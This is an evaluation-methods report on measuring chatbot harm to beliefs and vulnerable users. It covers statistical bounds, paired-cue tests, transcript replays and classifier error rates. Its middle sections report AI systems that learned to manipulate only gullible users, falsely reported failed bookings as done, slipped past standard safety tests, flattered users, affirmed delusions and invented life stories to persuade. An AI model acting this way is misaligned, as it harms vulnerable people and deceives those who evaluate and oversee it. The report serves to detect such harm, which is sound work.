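| Group | Hold the belief without the model | Hold it with the model | Newly harmed, at least | Newly harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards the claim (10% of people) | 91% | 93% | 2% | 9% |
| Everyone else (90%) | 1% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Whole sample, using both groups | 10% | 12% | 2% | 3.6% |
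| Whole sample, ignoring the groups | 10% | 12% | 2% | 12% |

A single question about prior belief reduced the upper bound from 12% to 3.6%. Splitting the sample by a trait can also raise the lower bound. If belief rises from 4% to 12% in one half of the sample and falls from 16% to 12% in the other, it still rises from 10% to 12% overall, but the model must have newly harmed at least 4% of the whole sample.

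Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Replacing private job counselling with a public programme would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. Without data on people's traits, the lower bound on the share who would lose out was zero. Adding those data raised the bound above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change would harm some people despite improving the average.

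The bounds assume that assignment is random, at least among people with the same traits, and that people with each set of traits could have been placed in either condition. They also assume that one participant's conversation doesn't influence another's beliefs. The bounds here are for a yes-or-no outcome, although Kallus also gives a more general formula. The results describe only the people studied, and reweighting can't make up for people who didn't take part if they would have responded differently.

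Evaluators also have to allow for sampling error in the bounds. With 1,000 people in each condition, the rise from 10% to 12% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the true lower bound could be zero.

For outcomes on a 0–100 scale, *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) gives bounds on how many people move by more than a chosen amount. Suppose 60% of the control group ends at 30 or below, but only 45% of the group that talked to the model ends at 50 or below. Then the model must have moved at least 15% of people by more than 20 points. An evaluator could use a related test from *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) to check whether the effect on, say, the tenth most affected participant exceeds 20 points.

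A model can also do harm indirectly, for instance by sending someone to a forum where other people persuade them. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives separate bounds for direct and indirect harm. The method could help a developer decide whether to change what the model argues or where it sends people.

### Estimate the effect on the most affected people

The share harmed does not show how far the model moves the people it affects most. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, studies the average effect among the worst-affected share of a population, a measure called conditional value at risk. When a larger effect is more harmful, the formula for the most affected share α is:

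T(α) = the smallest value, over all b, of b + E[max(δ − b, 0)] / α

δ is a person's own effect, and the best b is the effect at the edge of the most affected group. If one person in ten moves by 50 points and nobody else moves, the average effect is 5 points, but T(10%) is 50.

Nobody can observe δ, so T(α) also needs bounds. The lower bound is simple, because no tenth of the population can have a larger average effect than the most affected tenth. An evaluator can use half the data to predict which tenth the model will affect most, then measure the average effect on that tenth in the other half. If that average is 15 points, T(10%) is at least 15, apart from sampling error. The bound is valid even if the predictions are poor, but it will then be low.

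The upper bound depends on how much people with the same traits differ from one another. If nobody's effect exceeds the prediction for their traits by more than b points, T(α) is at most b points higher than the same average calculated from the predictions. It is often easier to set a limit on the standard deviation of the effects. In the simplest case, where the traits predict the same effect for everyone:

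T(α) ≤ average effect + standard deviation × √((1 − α) / α)

With an average effect of 9 points and a standard deviation of 5, the most affected tenth could move by an average of up to 24 points, and the most affected 1% by up to 59. So the uncertainty is greatest for the smallest groups. The standard deviation is also uncertain, as in the experiment on health conspiracies, so the evaluator should calculate these upper bounds for several plausible standard deviations.

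In the French job-counselling data, the average chance of finding work rose by 1.22 percentage points. But when Kallus used all the available traits to identify the people the change would help least, the average effect on the bottom 56% was negative. Using only four traits, Kallus found no significant risk. An evaluator who measures only age and party may therefore miss a badly affected group that those traits can't identify.

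For a yes-or-no belief, T(α) can be calculated from the share of people newly harmed. If that share is between 2% and 3.6%, everyone newly harmed fits within the most affected tenth of the population. The average rise in that tenth is then between 20 and 36 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the whole population.

The most affected people may not be the heavy consumers, so an evaluation should report both the effect on heavy consumers and bounds on the effect on the most affected people.

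### What to report

This table puts the invented results from this section into a template that an evaluator could use.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Average effect | 1.02 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.99) |
| Effect on heavy consumers, with the cut-off | Top 1%: 3 points (1.0 to 5.0) |
| Difference from everyone else | 2 points (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| Exposure-weighted effect | 2.6 points (1.0 to 4.2) if the top share is 80%; 1.1 points (0.2 to 2.0) if it is 5% |
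| Bounds on the share newly harmed | 2% to 3.6%, before sampling error |
| Bounds on the most affected tenth | Belief rises by 20 to 36 percentage points, before sampling error |
| Who was not sampled | People who refused tracking, failed the screening or were in crisis, with the number in each group where known |

A developer who would add safeguards if the exposure-weighted effect reached 2 points could not decide confidently from these results. The estimate is above that threshold if the top share is 80%, but the interval extends well below it. If the top share is 5%, the effect is probably under the threshold. Measuring the top share would help this developer more than recruiting another thousand ordinary participants.

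The last row matters because exclusions can remove most of the people who start a study. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 3,988 people entered the survey and the analysis included 1,290. Most of the others had not described a conspiracy theory they believed, so it made sense to leave them out of a study of debunking. In the second experiment, the number fell from 2,082 to 903, and 483 of those excluded had opened the survey on a mobile device. If the heaviest chatbot users mainly use their phones, excluding phone users would leave a serious gap in an evaluation of chatbots.

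The evaluator should also publish the number of people, the average outcome and the standard deviation for each exposure group in each condition. Other researchers could then recalculate the exposure-weighted effect once someone has measured how unevenly people are exposed to false content from chatbots.

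## Test how the model treats vulnerable users and look for rare harm after release

The experiments above give everyone the same model and compare how people respond. But a chatbot adapts its replies to what users tell it, so it may treat a lonely or gullible person differently. A general sample could miss this, and so could a sample of heavy consumers of misinformation if the people the model treats badly are a different group.

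### A model that learned whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how such a model could arise by accident. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and rewarded it for replies that users liked. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the replies with the best and worst ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

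In one of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging these acts, and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded harmful replies. The researchers cut the share of such users to 2%, and gave them background notes implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The notes on the other 98% implied they made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful acts when talking to the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result held even when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so the model presumably found other cues.

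When 2% of users approve of being encouraged and the other 98% don't, a model gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2%. This holds however small one of the groups is.

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy. Scores often barely changed, even for models whose users had all rewarded harm. The model with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. The tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, so they were unlikely to detect it.

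Attempts to reduce the harmful behavior sometimes made it harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior but improved its test scores. When a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of making them.

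The experiment used a language model instead of real people to judge what vulnerable users would reward, and each therapy conversation was a single exchange. The models were small by today's standards, though harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce this kind of targeting, but it doesn't show whether any released chatbot behaves this way.

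### Approval ratings in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results of OpenAI's pre-release tests and a small user trial had looked good.

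The cause resembles the one in the simulation, and the tests again missed the problem. But this flattery was obvious to ordinary users, who complained about it publicly. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, far fewer people would have noticed, and some of those users would have liked it.

Anthropic has since found that users do approve of some potentially harmful conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. The percentage of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or take over personal decisions.

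The team also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 prompts written to draw out such behaviour. Choosing the replies it scored highest neither reduced the harmful behaviour nor increased it much. Anthropic's preference model therefore seems safer to train on than raw user ratings, but it doesn't reliably discourage the behaviour.

### Change only the cues

An evaluator can look for targeting with pairs of prompts that differ only in what they reveal about the user. Williams and colleagues did this on a small scale to illustrate their results, giving the trained model two nearly identical user descriptions that differed in the user's character traits.

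A fuller test might use two versions of a message from someone who takes a heart drug, has read that it does nothing and is thinking of stopping. In one, the person adds, "I live alone and you're the only one I trust." In the other, the person mentions living with a sister and usually talking these things over with her. The question and the length stay the same. A third version with an irrelevant detail, such as a recent house move, would show whether any personal remark changes the reply.

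The replies can differ, since a good model might urge the isolated person more strongly to ring a doctor. The graders should therefore judge harm, for instance whether a reply encourages the person to stop the drug, fails to mention the danger or discourages them from asking anyone else. They should also record refusals that leave the person without help. As far as possible, they shouldn't know which version of the message each reply answers.

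Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 pairs and gets these results.

| | Harmful reply without the cue | Safe reply without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply with the cue | 100 | 30 |
| Safe reply with the cue | 10 | 860 |

The model gives a harmful reply to 13% of the messages with the cue and 11% of those without it. The 2-point difference comes entirely from the 40 pairs in which only one reply is harmful, and its margin of error is about 1.2 points. With 2,000 unrelated messages, the margin would be about 2.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

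The main weakness of a paired test is that the evaluator has to guess which cues matter. A model might respond to poor spelling, religious language or messages sent at four in the morning, and a test that mentions only loneliness would miss this. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting a model's outputs on the kind of prompts used to train it, but only the developer can do that. Outsiders can test a wide range of cues, including some from real conversations.

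A paired test measures the model's output, not whether anyone believes it. But it needs no participants, so it can test how the model treats people who are too ill to take part in a persuasion experiment.

### Replay conversations that went wrong

In real conversations, signs of vulnerability build up over many messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings in about a fifth of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts.

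Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned chat histories from 18 such users into a test. (This is a different team from the Moore and colleagues who measured visits to untrustworthy websites.) They selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each. After each user message, a newer model read the conversation so far and wrote a reply. Another model scored the reply for harmful behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then discarded the reply and returned to the original transcript for the next test.

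Behaviours linked to delusions appeared in 86% of the original replies and 16% of replies from GPT-5.4. But the researchers had picked these passages because the original replies were bad, so any model would probably do better on a second attempt. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals, the behaviours appeared in 50% of its replies. The fair comparison is therefore between 50% and 16%, a fall of about 35 points instead of 71.

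Other companies' models did less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed these behaviours in 64% of replies and a version of Grok 4.20 in 70%. Larger models weren't consistently safer than smaller ones. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the scores.

The most useful result for an evaluator is that adding 350 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is close to a paired test, because the user's latest message stays the same and only the history changes. The pairing may be imperfect, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. Even so, an evaluator who tests only short conversations could judge a model safer than it is for the people who use it most.

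OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that, in the company's own tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that the company chose cases its models were getting wrong, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

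Judging the replies is hard even for experts. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the API. It quotes a reviewer who saw GPT-5 redirect a user and reinforce their delusion in the same sentence. A yes-or-no score for that reply could not record both effects.

Replaying transcripts can't show whether a better reply would have changed the rest of the conversation. To detect targeting, an evaluator also needs a comparison group, such as equally long conversations from users who came to no harm. The evaluator could replay both sets and check whether the model behaves worse with the vulnerable users.

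### What usage records contain

After release, developers can look for harm in real conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates, but OpenAI's are percentages of weekly ChatGPT users, while Anthropic's are percentages of conversations.

| Company | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
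| OpenAI | Users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical paper on psychosis associated with chatbots, applies the first two rates to 800 million weekly users and gets about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Over a year, the first group could total about 560,000 people if the same users show signs every week, or as many as 29 million if they are different each time. Evaluators need to know which is closer, because fewer people in lasting trouble need a different response from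 many people who each have one bad week.

Anthropic's figures come from 1.5 million Claude conversations in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues used software to read them. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe distortion of beliefs included confirming delusions and providing invented information.

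Claude rarely made things up outright. More often, it agreed with something the user already believed, and the user then elaborated on it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in a crisis, and harmful patterns were more common in these conversations.

To convert a rate of severe conversations into a rate of affected users, we need to know how those conversations are spread across users. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week. If the severe ones fall at random, about 1.5% of users have at least one. If they all come from users whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% of users are affected, but each has 20. Anthropic analysed each conversation separately, so we can't use its data to distinguish these cases.

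### Why the rates do not establish cause

People had delusions and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed, and some people now tell a chatbot about theirs. OpenAI's rates count these people whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or made no difference. *An Echo Chamber of One* uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link.

Anthropic's records come closer, because they include what the chatbot said and sometimes what the user did next. Some users wrote that Claude had opened their eyes, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But we don't know what these people would have done otherwise, so we can't tell how much of this Claude caused. The records also miss anyone who never came back to describe what happened, and people who still hold a false belief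 have no reason to report it as harm.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Harmful patterns became more common in user-rated conversations during 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise was gradual, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

A developer could get better evidence by giving an update to a random selection of users first. Suppose 0.07% of people with the old model show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. The developer would need about 620,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of a fifth, to 0.084%. Academic researchers couldn't recruit that many, but the two groups together would be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

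The new model might also make people more willing to talk about their symptoms, which would raise the rate without anyone being more ill. The developer should therefore also survey some people in both groups. Comparing the groups would measure only the difference between the two models. Experiments that pay people to stop using AI are better suited to measuring the effect of having a chatbot at all.

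### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among n users is:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a harm affects one in 1,000 users, an evaluator who watches 1,000 users has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 users, or roughly three divided by the rate. If the evaluator watches 3,000 users and sees no harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would be 800,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

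A single case doesn't prove that the model caused the person's crisis. If one person in 1,000 would have had such a crisis anyway, and the model doubles that rate, an experiment would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These numbers fall sharply if the evaluator knows which users to watch. Suppose the harm affects one in ten of the most exposed 1% and nobody else. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but observing 29 of these heavy users gives a 95% chance of seeing a case. The evaluator would have to screen about 2,900 people to find them, which costs much less than following 3,000 people for months. If the harm falls on a different group, an evaluator who watches only heavy users would miss it and be falsely reassured.

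### Why most alarms can be false

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers use classifiers, which are programs that flag the conversations that seem to show a problem. Two figures describe their accuracy. Sensitivity is the percentage of conversations with a real problem that they flag, and specificity is the percentage of other conversations that they don't flag.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 999. So only 90 of its 1,089 flags are right:

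share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

A developer who simply counted the flags would report a rate of 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. If the developer knows the error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives the correct 0.1%. But if the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9%, the result is 0.21%, more than double the true rate. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the rates it reports for rare problems.

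The researchers who studied the 19 chat histories checked two kinds of flag by hand, confirming 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). Flags would probably be less reliable in ordinary use. If violent thoughts were ten times rarer and the program made false alarms at the same rate, about 14% of its flags for violent thoughts would be right.

Anthropic reports that more than 95% of its classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the classifier wrongly rated one in 20 of them severe, these mistakes alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the published 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not precise estimates.

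Missed cases are harder to measure than false alarms. In the example, the classifier misses ten harmful conversations among almost 99,000 unflagged ones, so a person would have to read about 9,900 to find one. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says its classifier sometimes let harmful content through because it underestimated how serious the content was. Evaluators can reduce the reading by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag, but they should also check some unflagged conversations at random, because a classifier may give its lowest scores to the kind of harm it doesn't recognise.

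A second classifier can remove many false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 89% of the conversations that both flagged would be real cases. In practice, both are likely to misclassify the same kinds of conversations, such as those in which a user is writing a crime story.

### The missing real-world effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked in politics and on social media for the persuasive effects that experiments suggest AI should have, and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more. Foreign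 influence operations that used ChatGPT also attracted little attention from real people.

Simon adds that changing a view people already hold is even harder than getting their attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives the weak real-world record more weight than the experiments and puts AI's persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch allows for notable exceptions, and describes an experiment outside the laboratory in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users, partly by inventing life stories, including one about being a rape victim.

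The evidence from the polls is weak, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to a chatbot. The text-message campaign is more informative. At most about three in every 1,000 voters had a long conversation with the chatbot. Even if it had persuaded a fifth of them, roughly the effect of the openly persuasive conversation in the eight-week experiment, it would have gained less than one vote per 1,000 voters contacted. The election result would therefore look the same whether the chatbot was very persuasive or not persuasive at all.

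Tadepalli and Simon make a strong case that AI is not yet changing the minds of whole electorates, but their argument applies much less to people who seek out long conversations with a chatbot. If chatbots made delusions worse in 1% of the 560,000 people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be 5,600 people, or seven in every million users. No election result or opinion poll would reveal the harm. Tadepalli doesn't claim otherwise, since the essay covers only political and social media persuasion.

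National data could hide such harm, but that is no evidence that it exists. To find out, researchers need records that would contain it, and public complaints are one source. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, analysed more than 50,000 Reddit posts and comments about seven chatbots and found that people mostly discussed unreliable answers. But a person whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy would be unlikely to complain about it there.

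Medical records can reveal harm that the patient hasn't recognised. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. The true number could be much higher, because many patients may never mention a chatbot and many doctors may not ask. Clinics could ask every new patient about chatbot use and check whether heavy use is more common among those with delusions. They would also need to establish whether the heavy use or the delusions came first.
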